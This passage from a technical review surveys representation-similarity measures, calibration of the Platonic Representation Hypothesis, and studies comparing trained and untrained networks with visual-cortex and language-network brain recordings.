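Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether similarity measures respond to changes that matter. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the lowest-variance ones. They counted a change as detectable if its distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different seeds. They also trained probes on the reduced layer to classify film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Orthogonal Procrustes, an older measure, rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

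| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy, down from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of most of the information the probe could use. CKA between a network and its own initialization could therefore stay high even when the network has learned a lot, if training mainly changes low-variance directions. PWCCA was more sensitive to this loss but too sensitive to the random seed. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as less similar to layer 7 of a second BERT, trained from a different seed, than to any other layer of the first.

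Ding and colleagues also tested how well each measure's distances tracked differences in the networks' performance. CKA did best when the layers differed in depth, with rank correlations of about 0.9 with differences in probe accuracy. PWCCA and Procrustes did better than CKA when components were missing. For language models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 with differences in accuracy on two unusual test sets. Procrustes was the most consistent across the language tests.

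CKA can also change a great deal when the network's behavior hardly changes, as *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed by altering models' representations. The paper traces part of the problem to outliers. If one photograph produces very large activations in both networks, it dominates both lists of inner products, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the networks represent the other photographs.

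*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA close to zero, just because one of them duplicates some features. If network A in the example had 100 copies of its cat-or-truck unit instead of one, the copies would add no information, but its CKA with the original network A would be 0.20. A low CKA between a trained network and its initialization therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the network learned.

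### The claim that large models converge

These problems affect a prominent claim about large models, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that their representations were more alike in more capable models. One of their measures takes the ten nearest neighbors of each photograph in the vision model and the ten nearest neighbors of its caption in the language model, and counts how many they have in common.

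Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 photographs and captions and 204 pairs of models. They point out that larger models can score higher by chance. Their layers have more units, which raises CKA. They also have more layers, and because the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, more pairs mean more chances of a high score. For a model with 24 layers and one with 32, there are 768 pairs.

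To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and searched all pairs of layers again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold c that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max((observed − c) / (1 − c), 0)

An observed CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if c is 0.5, and 0.5 if c is 0.2.

After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbor overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of how many units the models have. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more alike in which inputs are close neighbors, but not in the distances between those inputs or in the overall arrangement.

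Two later papers dispute how far that conclusion goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures is misleading, because neighbor overlap ignores exact distances and CKA doesn't. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, the measure links all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, the trend flattened.

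Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the shared tree is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor comparison.

Shi and colleagues also question whether CKA's trend disappears. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this reversal to calibrating the maximum over layers, whose chance level depends on how many directions the activations effectively vary in. When they compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

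According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbors collapses on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbors stays fixed. At least part of this drop occurs because ten neighbors are 1% of 1,000 inputs but 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger set tests agreement over much shorter distances. Overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their experiments when the number of neighbors grew with the number of inputs. More capable models seem to agree more on which inputs are neighbors, but the level of agreement depends on how fine a distinction the researcher tests.

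None of these calibrations uses an untrained network. Shuffling the captions tests whether the two representations are related at all, and two untrained networks that received the same photographs would easily pass such a test. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting encoders from hidden backdoors, compares trained models with randomly initialized copies. The trained models' alignment was 30 to 100 times higher on both metrics, which makes it unlikely that architecture alone explains the alignment. These ratios don't show that the trained models were close to full agreement, because ratios this large are possible only when the untrained models' alignment is very low.

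### Comparing a change with repeated training runs

Researchers who study fine-tuning often want to know whether it changed a model consistently. An untrained network is of little use for this, because the base model has already learned so much that any fine-tuned version will differ from an untrained network. Researchers need to compare two runs of the same fine-tuning procedure and measure how much they differ.

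| Null | What the researcher compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Trained networks with random ones of the same architecture | Does the similarity require learning? |
| Shuffled pairs | Matching inputs with mismatched ones in the same networks | Are the two representations related at all? |
| Repeated runs | The change from the base model with the differences between runs | Is the change larger than the variation between runs? |

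*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds this last kind of null for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. It uses sparse autoencoders to find which latents in two layers are active together on 500 texts, and keeps the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the number of links found in only one of them divided by the number found in either.

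The comparison covered three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column gives the number of runs that ended up further from the base model than any two runs were from each other.

| Method | Distance from the base model | Distance between runs | Runs beyond the variation |
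|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT changed the links consistently, and Chen and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B. But two SFT runs differed by more than half as much as either differed from the base model, so a researcher with only one run would have attributed many accidental changes to SFT. The results for DPO and GRPO don't rule out a change that all the runs share but that is small compared with the variation between them. The GRPO model had become more accurate at its task.

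As with untrained networks, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can get. For the four SFT runs with new seeds, the minimum is 1/5, however large the change. Comparing all pairs of runs gives six distances but doesn't lower this limit. Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence that SFT and DPO differ. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. If the two methods had the same effect, the chance of such a complete separation in either direction would be at most 2 in 70, or about 0.029.

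The base model is another useful control. In the original Qwen model, the top 1% of active latents in the later layer received 42.7% of the total link weight. The GRPO model had about the same concentration. A researcher who looked only at the GRPO model could have mistaken this concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning.

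## Comparisons with visual cortex

Researchers also compare networks with brains, using methods similar to linear readouts and CKA. Networks trained to recognize objects predict activity in the brain's visual areas better than older hand-built models do. Many researchers have concluded that learning to recognize objects leads networks to represent images as the brain does. Researchers can test this conclusion with an untrained network, because its match with the brain can't come from learning.

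Signals from the eyes reach the cortex in area V1, where neurons respond to contrast and edges in a small part of the image. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. Researchers record neurons in monkeys with electrodes, but in humans they mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue (voxels) that each contain a great many neurons.

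### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts brain responses from a network's activations. The usual procedure is:

1. Show a person or a monkey a set of images and record the response y of each voxel or neuron.
2. Run the same images through the frozen network and record the activations X of one layer.
3. On some of the images, find the weights β that minimize |Xβ − y|² + α|β|². This is ridge regression. The penalty α keeps the weights small, which is necessary because a layer usually has more units than there are images.
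4. Predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the measurements.

An encoding model is therefore a readout trained on brain data instead of labels.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out which properties of a layer determine the prediction error. They split the layer's activations into principal components and wrote the error after fitting p images as

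E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), with Eᵢ(p) proportional to 1 / (p λᵢ + κ)²

Here λᵢ is the size of component i, Wᵢ is the share of the brain response that lies along it, and κ is the same for all components. Ridge regression learns large components first. If p λᵢ is nine times κ, for example, the error remaining along component i is a hundredth of that along a component whose size is close to zero. A layer predicts the brain well if the brain's responses lie mostly along the layer's large components.

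### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting any weights. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the network's two activation patterns are, usually as 1 minus their correlation across units. This produces a list of values, with 258,840 entries for 720 images. The same calculation on the voxel responses produces a second list, and the score is the correlation between the two lists, often a rank correlation.

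RSA resembles CKA, but CKA first subtracts each unit's mean over all images, and the usual form of RSA does not. RSA also does not reweight the units, while an encoding model can give a large weight to a few useful units and little or no weight to the rest. An untrained network could therefore score well with an encoding model and badly with RSA, or the reverse.

### Noise ceilings

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not score 1. A noise ceiling estimates the best possible score. Researchers commonly estimate its lower bound by comparing each person's data with the average of everyone else's. A perfect model could score higher than this, because that average is noisy too. For the upper bound, they include the person's own data in the average.

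The upper bound of the noise ceiling is uninformative with very few people. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) shuffled the image labels separately for each of three people, so that their data had nothing in common. The upper bound for V1 was still 0.548, close to the 0.572 for the real data, because each person's data made up a third of the average it was compared with. The lower bound correctly fell to zero.

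The choice of ceiling also affects how good a model looks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 pretrained image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. With linear encoding models, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as one other person's brain did in almost every area. Averaging the other nine brains gave a substantially higher ceiling. Many quite different models also tied for first place. If the measure separates trained networks this poorly, a tie between a trained and an untrained network is weak evidence that they process images in the same way.

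### Untrained networks that resemble the cortex

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, used representational similarity analysis to compare AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with human inferotemporal cortex (IT). They trained one version of the network with labels and another without. A version with random weights resembled IT more closely than either trained network did. This was surprising because IT is the area where learning about objects should matter most.

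Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, looked for architectural features that make untrained networks resemble the brain. In their convolutional networks, pooling reduced the number of positions in the image from layer to layer, while the number of filters grew, up to a very wide last layer. They fitted linear encoding models to recordings from monkey V4 and IT and from early, intermediate and high-level visual areas in humans.

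Untrained convolutional networks predicted brain activity better as they got wider, and ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that the best came close to classic pretrained models. The theory of random features predicts some improvement with width for any architecture. But widening untrained transformers and fully connected networks improved their predictions relatively little, so the number of random features can't fully explain the convolutional networks' gains. Convolution and pooling seem to make the added features more useful, perhaps for the same reason that random filters followed by pooling help a readout recognize objects.

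Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude in their commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, that structure alone can help to explain why networks resemble brains. The evidence supports little more than that. An encoding model still fits many weights to brain data, even when the network is untrained, and the fact that an untrained network comes close to an older pretrained one doesn't mean that training adds nothing.

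*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* makes the stronger claim that networks with random weights can beat pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. The researchers found these networks through an evolutionary search for architectures that match the brain. The resulting architectures therefore contain information about the brain data even though the search never adjusts a weight, much as a learned mask contains information about its training images. A fair comparison would apply the same search to the pretrained networks.

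### What training adds

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, reached the opposite conclusion from Truzzi and Cusack about the same brain area. They compared trained and untrained versions of nine architectures with human IT responses to 62 object images. The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance. Reweighting each layer's principal components to fit IT further improved the match on images and people not used for the fitting. After training and fitting, all nine architectures did about equally well, which suggests that the exact architecture matters less once a network is trained.

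The benefit of training depends on the brain area. Canatar and colleagues used 32 trained networks, as well as randomly initialized ones, to fit encoding models to monkey recordings. Training clearly reduced the prediction error in V2, V4 and IT but made only a small difference in V1. In a chapter of a 2025 thesis, Farahat similarly reports that sufficiently complex random networks predict early visual cortex well but late visual cortex less well.

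To find out why training helped in IT, Canatar and colleagues combined the component sizes λᵢ from a trained ResNet-50 with the alignments Wᵢ from an untrained one, and vice versa. The error was low whenever the alignments came from the trained network, regardless of the component sizes. The sizes fell much faster from the largest component to the smallest in the untrained network, but this had little effect on the error. Training helped mainly by aligning the network's components with the directions in which IT responses vary.

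Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks and compared them with monkey neurons and with the mistakes primates make in recognizing objects. For the behavioral comparison, they trained a classifier on each network's activations for 2,160 labeled images, then checked whether it confused the same objects as primates did on 240 new images.

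Before training, some networks predicted neural responses fairly well, but every network's match to primate behavior was close to zero. Recognizing objects is a harder test for random features because the classifier has to separate the objects before its mistakes can resemble a primate's. The untrained layers probably preserved enough information about contrast and texture to predict part of the neural response without making objects easy to tell apart.

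Before training, two families of convolutional networks, ResNets and EfficientNets, had the highest neural scores. Vision transformers scored lower, and so did ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows partly from transformers. Convolution alone is therefore not enough to give an untrained network a high score. With enough training data, the architectures reached similar scores.

Additional training helped most for behavior, then for IT, V4, V2 and V1, in that order. The training data also mattered. Training a network on more than a million images of handwritten digits hardly changed its match with the brain. According to the fitted curves, neural scores level off at about 0.48 of the maximum however much computation goes into training, while behavioral scores keep rising.

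### An untrained advantage at V1

Since training adds little at V1, an untrained network could plausibly match V1 better than a trained one, and Leutenegger at first reported that it did. The brain data were fMRI recordings from the THINGS dataset, taken while three people each looked once at the same 720 photographs of objects. The trained network had three convolutional layers and had learned to classify 8,000 small images from CIFAR-10. Its first layer scored 0.022 against V1 by RSA, and the same layer in an untrained copy scored 0.053, averaged over five seeds. The lower bound of the noise ceiling was 0.051, so the untrained network seemed to match V1 about as well as this test could measure.

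In a second paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) found that the advantage depended on the size of the photographs. It was 0.030 when they were 224 pixels wide and disappeared at 32 pixels, the size the network had trained on. Leutenegger also reports a baseline that makes the original result much less impressive. Replacing the network with each photograph's average brightness gave a score of 0.054.

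*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained networks' advantage to how the analysis had normalized the voxels. It supersedes the V1 claims in the two earlier papers, which now both carry a note saying so. It also adds a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people saw the same 515 images three times each in a stronger scanner.

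It also fits encoding models by ridge regression, following a plan written in advance. The next table gives the typical correlation between predicted and measured responses in V1. The baseline in the first row has no learned features. It divides each photograph into a grid of 16 squares and records the brightness and local contrast of each, for 32 numbers per photograph, compared with 512 for the networks.

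| Model of V1 | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

In V1, the trained network beat the untrained one in both datasets, with every grid size and in all eight people in NSD, but the simple baseline beat both networks. The baseline's advantage is specific to V1, since the networks did better than it in an area that responds to objects in NSD. Comparing only trained and untrained networks in V1 may therefore measure which network represents brightness and contrast in the more convenient form.

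### How the normalization created the advantage

Some voxels respond more strongly than others to any photograph. Researchers usually remove these differences by subtracting each voxel's mean response and dividing by its standard deviation. They can compute both over the whole experiment or separately for each scanning session. Leutenegger had used the whole experiment, but the 720 photographs all came from a single session, in which the voxels' means differed from their overall means, so the responses to all 720 still shared a pattern after normalization.

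The table shows the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's under each normalization.

| Normalization of each voxel | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

In NSD, the images were spread over 30 sessions, so normalizing over the whole experiment left no common pattern. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained advantage would appear in NSD without normalization, and recorded the prediction before downloading the raw data. The advantage appeared in all eight people, which supports the explanation much better than fitting it to the original data after the fact would have.

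A simplified example shows how a common pattern can distort RSA. Suppose the V1 response to each photograph is the sum of two patterns. One is common to all the photographs and has a size of 3 in a strong response and 2 in a weak one. The other is unique to the photograph, has a size of 1, and is unrelated to all the other patterns. The distance (1 minus the correlation) is then 0.10 between two strong responses, 0.15 between a strong and a weak one, and 0.20 between two weak ones, whatever the photographs show. RSA would therefore mostly compare how strongly V1 responded. If half the responses are strong and the researcher first subtracts each voxel's mean across photographs, two strong responses are no more alike than two weak ones.

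The real data behaved similarly. Leutenegger computed distances from response strength alone and correlated them with the actual V1 distances in NSD. The correlation was 0.88 without normalization and 0.07 with normalization within sessions. Response strength in V1 partly followed the photograph's contrast.

The untrained network predicted which photographs would evoke a strong response about as well as the trained one. In NSD, its response strength had a correlation of 0.189 with that of V1, compared with 0.187 for the trained network. But response strength had more influence on the untrained network's distances, which had a correlation of 0.56 with distances based on strength alone, against 0.21 for the trained network's. The brain's distances and the untrained network's therefore both mostly reflected response strength, which raised the correlation between them. When Leutenegger removed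 the effect of response strength from both, the untrained network's advantage in NSD fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

Standardizing the network's units instead of the voxels also removed most of the advantage. Encoding models were unaffected, because ridge regression fits a separate constant for each voxel and the score depends only on how each voxel's response varies between images.

The way a researcher sets up an untrained network can affect its RSA score more than training does. Batch normalization layers store the mean and variance of each feature, which start at 0 and 1. Leutenegger made a second untrained network by computing these means and variances from CIFAR-10 images and leaving the weights random. In one person, the two untrained networks' RSA scores differed by 0.047, while the supposed advantage over the trained network was 0.028. The two untrained networks' encoding scores differed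 by 0.002.

Batch normalization also caused an error in a third paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), which had reported that two biologically inspired learning rules preserve a network's similarity to V1 better than standard training does. A bug made the networks trained with these two rules normalize each batch of test images by its own statistics, while the other networks used stored values. With the bug fixed, one of the two rules did worse than standard training.

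The new explanation is incomplete. In THINGS, the untrained network still has an advantage of 0.023 even when one measures distances in a way that a common pattern can't affect, and nobody knows why. This advantage is absent in NSD. The paper also reports that 24 of its 88 predictions failed, and that Leutenegger already knew some of the THINGS results when running the main analysis.

Across 28 ways of doing RSA in THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, with no clear difference in the other 14. With NSD's standard normalization, it was ahead in none and behind in 13. The paper did not reanalyze Truzzi and Cusack's data, so their IT result may have a different cause. Kazemian and colleagues used fitted encoding models, so their results for widened networks should be unaffected.

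### Units selective for numbers and faces

Some researchers look for single units that behave like specialized neurons, rather than comparing whole layers with brain areas. Some neurons in monkeys respond most to a certain number of items, and others respond most to faces. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder found number-selective units in a network trained only to recognize objects. These units made up 9.6% of a late layer (3,601 of 37,632).

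Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, repeated the test on an AlexNet with random weights. They used pictures of up to 30 dots in three versions: one with dots of about the same size, one with a constant total dot area, and one with items of different shapes that filled a similar region. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activity depended significantly on the number of items (p < 0.01) but not on the version of the picture or on a combination of the two.

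In the untrained network, a little under a tenth of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed the test for number selectivity. Such units can therefore appear without learning to recognize objects, which removes the most interesting explanation of the 2019 result. Kim and colleagues also suggested that the number sense of newborn animals could arise from random connections.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They searched a randomly initialized AlexNet for units that responded significantly more to faces than to other objects and scrambled faces. A classifier using only these units' activity could detect faces.

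Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the 2019 study used too few pictures for so many units and that the same analysis would find number units in any random network. Among 43,264 units that ignore number, about 430 would still show a significant effect of number at p < 0.01. Chance alone can't account for several thousand, but the second half of the test, which requires no significant effect of features such as dot size, is also too easy to pass. With few pictures, a unit that does depend on dot size may show no significant effect of it and so count as a pure number unit.

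Selection also makes the units look more strongly tuned to number than they are. If a researcher groups units by the number they respond to most and plots each group's average activity on the same pictures used for grouping, each curve will peak at the group's preferred number even if the activity is pure noise. The researcher needs to test the units on new pictures to find out whether the preference is real.

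The other objection is that the units may respond to something simpler that changes with number. Even when the total area of the dots is constant, the total length of their edges grows with their number. For n round dots with a total area A, this length is 2√(πAn), so four times as many dots have twice as much edge. A unit that adds up edges would therefore respond more to larger numbers in every version of the pictures. Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022) found that the overall contrast of such pictures closely follows the number of items and depends little on their size or spacing, and that early visual cortex responds accordingly.

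Kim and colleagues' explanation is compatible with this objection. They propose that a unit prefers a medium number because it adds up inputs from some units whose activity rises with number and others whose activity falls. If those units respond to contrast, the network has a signal useful for estimating number but no separate representation of it. Testing this would require pictures in which contrast and number vary independently.

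Baek and colleagues made a stronger case for faces by controlling their images for low-level properties such as brightness and contrast. The shared layout of faces could still explain the result, since front-facing photographs of faces resemble each other more than photographs of chairs do. A random filter that matches the rough arrangement of light and dark in one face will match it in most others. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for several other kinds of object, so random networks don't seem to have a special preference for faces.

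## Comparisons with the brain's responses to language

Researchers also fit encoding models that use a language model's activations to predict brain recordings of people reading or hearing the same text. The recordings usually come from the language network, a group of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three datasets that later studies have reused.

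| Dataset | What people did | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI |
| Fedorenko2016 | Read eight-word sentences, one word at a time | Electrodes on the surface of the brain |
| Blank2014 | Listened to stories of about five minutes | fMRI |

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, came close to the noise ceiling on the first two datasets and reached 32% of it on the third. The ceiling for Pereira2018 is a correlation of 0.32, so a model that reaches it explains only about 10% of the variation in the measured responses. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction.

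But the same models scored well above chance with random weights, and architectures that did well untrained tended to do well after training. *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models* (Ware, 2024) reports that training raised scores in the study by 53% on average. Random word vectors with the same number of dimensions as a GPT-2 XL layer scored only 15% as high as the untrained GPT-2 XL, so the number of features can't explain its score. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the architecture contributes a good deal.

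Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, followed dozens of small transformers through training and compared them with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. Random networks had an average correlation of 0.019 with the fMRI data and 0.018 with the MEG data, both tiny but highly statistically significant. The best scores during training were 0.056 for fMRI and 0.039 for MEG.

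Brain scores correlated with the networks' accuracy at predicting words, at 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, but the most accurate networks had slightly lower brain scores than some less accurate ones. The noise ceiling for MEG was only 0.020. The random networks almost reached it and the trained ones far exceeded it, so it is clearly an underestimate. Expressing scores as a share of this ceiling would make the random networks look nearly perfect.

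### Two untrained versions of GPT-2

In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) studied how much text a model needs to predict brain responses well. They trained GPT-2 on between 1 million and 1 billion words and tested it on Pereira2018. With 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, its score was not significantly different from the fully trained model's, but with 10 million words it was significantly lower.

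Hosseini and colleagues also tested two untrained networks. One used the standard initialization from the Hugging Face software library and scored well above chance (p < 0.0001). The other had all its weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and its score was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.14).

The standard initialization also draws the large weight matrices from narrow Gaussians. The clearest difference is in layer normalization, which brings each token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a scale. These scales start at 1 in the standard network, but in the all-Gaussian network they are random numbers about 0.02 in size, half of them negative, so the attention layers receive much weaker signals.

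A rough calculation for the first attention layer suggests why this matters. A random matrix with 768 inputs and a standard deviation of 0.02 multiplies the size of its input by 0.02 × √768, or about 0.55. Attention applies two such matrices, which gives 0.31, and averaging over ten unrelated tokens reduces this to about 0.1. The word's own vector, which skips the attention layer and is added to its output, has entries of about 0.03. In the standard network, the context therefore contributes roughly as much as the word itself or more, depending on the library's exact settings. In the all-Gaussian network, the context contributes about 50 times less, which is under a tenth of the word's own contribution.

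Hosseini and colleagues represented each sentence by the activations for its last word. If the calculation is right, the all-Gaussian network gave the regression little information about the rest of the sentence. This would fit their finding that activity still reached the network's upper layers. However, Ware describes an earlier version of the experiment in which only the first of the twelve blocks had the new weights. In that version, the later blocks could still have mixed in context, so the explanation would be incomplete.

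Both networks are untrained in the sense that no data ever changed their weights. Hosseini and colleagues point out that engineers choose initializations that help networks learn, so the standard starting weights are partly a product of earlier experiments. They compare this to how evolution may prepare a brain for learning. In their view, the scores of untrained models don't show that architecture alone can predict brain activity.

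The all-Gaussian network still depends on a choice of weights, though, as any network does, and this choice may nearly disable attention, so it isn't a purer test of architecture. To measure what training added, a researcher should use the standard initialization, since that is where training starts. Using the all-Gaussian network would credit training with everything the standard network could already do. A claim about architecture needs evidence that the result holds under several reasonable initializations.

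Hosseini and colleagues also used the untrained networks to judge a benchmark. Both networks did reliably better than chance at predicting how long people take to read each word, so the researchers doubted that this benchmark measures how models represent language and moved its results to the supplement.

### A shallow network with random attention

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, looked for the parts of a transformer that let it predict the brain's responses to language without training. They assembled a single Llama 2 block with random weights, one component at a time. Using the test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network, they selected the 4,096 units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words.

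The last token's vector alone scored close to zero, even after a feedforward layer. Adding attention raised the score considerably, but averaging the tokens worked almost as well. A tokenizer that splits rare words into several pieces did better than one that keeps words whole, probably because the number of pieces indicates how rare a word is. The final design, called SUMA, passes the tokens twice through the same random attention layer, which has 512 heads.

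The table gives correlations with brain data. In Tuckute2024, people read 1,000 unrelated sentences, and in Wehbe2014 they read a chapter of a Harry Potter book.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL, trained | GPT-2 XL, untrained | Llama 2 7B, trained | Llama 2 7B, untrained | SUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Blank2014 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
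| Tuckute2024 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Wehbe2014 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the human language system may work like SUMA, as a simple encoder that prepares input for other parts of the brain. They chose SUMA's design based on its scores on the first three datasets, so only the last two are independent tests. SUMA did best on one of them and worse than both trained models on the other.

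Random attention also improved next-word prediction, a task that involves no brain data. The researchers trained one transformer block to predict the next word from either random token vectors or SUMA's selected units. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, was 60 with the random vectors and 22 with SUMA's units. With two trained blocks, the perplexities were 20 and 17, so random attention helped much less when the trained part of the model was larger.

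### Sentence length, position and data splits

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the three datasets used by Schrimpf and colleagues and found a problem with earlier studies' random assignment of sentences to training and test sets. Brain signals change slowly, so responses to neighboring sentences resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to language. With a random split, the regression could learn the typical response during a passage from two of its sentences and use it to predict the other two.

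Feghhi and colleagues tested how well features with no information about the words could predict brain responses. The features give each passage its own pattern, which changes smoothly from one sentence to the next. With random train-test splits, these features predicted the responses in Pereira2018 better than GPT-2 XL did. On Blank2014, they explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL.

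The researchers then kept each passage or story entirely in either the training or the test set. On Pereira2018, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers nearly reversed. On Blank2014, the trained model no longer predicted responses in any brain region significantly better than chance.

Under this stricter split, the untrained GPT-2 XL's score on Pereira2018 also had a simple explanation. A sentence's length in words and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of the variance the network explained in the dataset's first experiment and 100% in the second. After correction for multiple tests, adding the network to these two features didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

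A random network encodes sentence length because its nonlinear function turns inputs with an average of zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues added up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, so doubling the number of tokens roughly doubled this positive component. The network encodes position because it adds a fixed random vector for each place in the text. The explanation for length depends partly on adding up tokens, whereas Schrimpf and colleagues had used only the last one. But on this dataset, the untrained network generally scored lower with the last token than with the sum.

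The same two features accounted for less of the variance that the trained GPT-2 XL explained. The table shows how much of that variance simpler features also explained.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus word vectors that ignore context | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Word vectors come from training on text, so the second row includes an effect of learning, but most of that effect requires no understanding of words in context. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The pattern of brain scores across layers matched neither how predictable words were nor how much each layer compressed its input. High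 scores may therefore mostly reflect shared information about word meanings.

The problem with random splits also affects the comparison of the two untrained GPT-2 networks, since Feghhi and colleagues list Hosseini and colleagues' study among those that used such splits. A random network that mixes in words from earlier sentences gives all sentences in a passage similar vectors. With random splits, this similarity gives the network an advantage even if the similarity has nothing to do with how the brain processes language.

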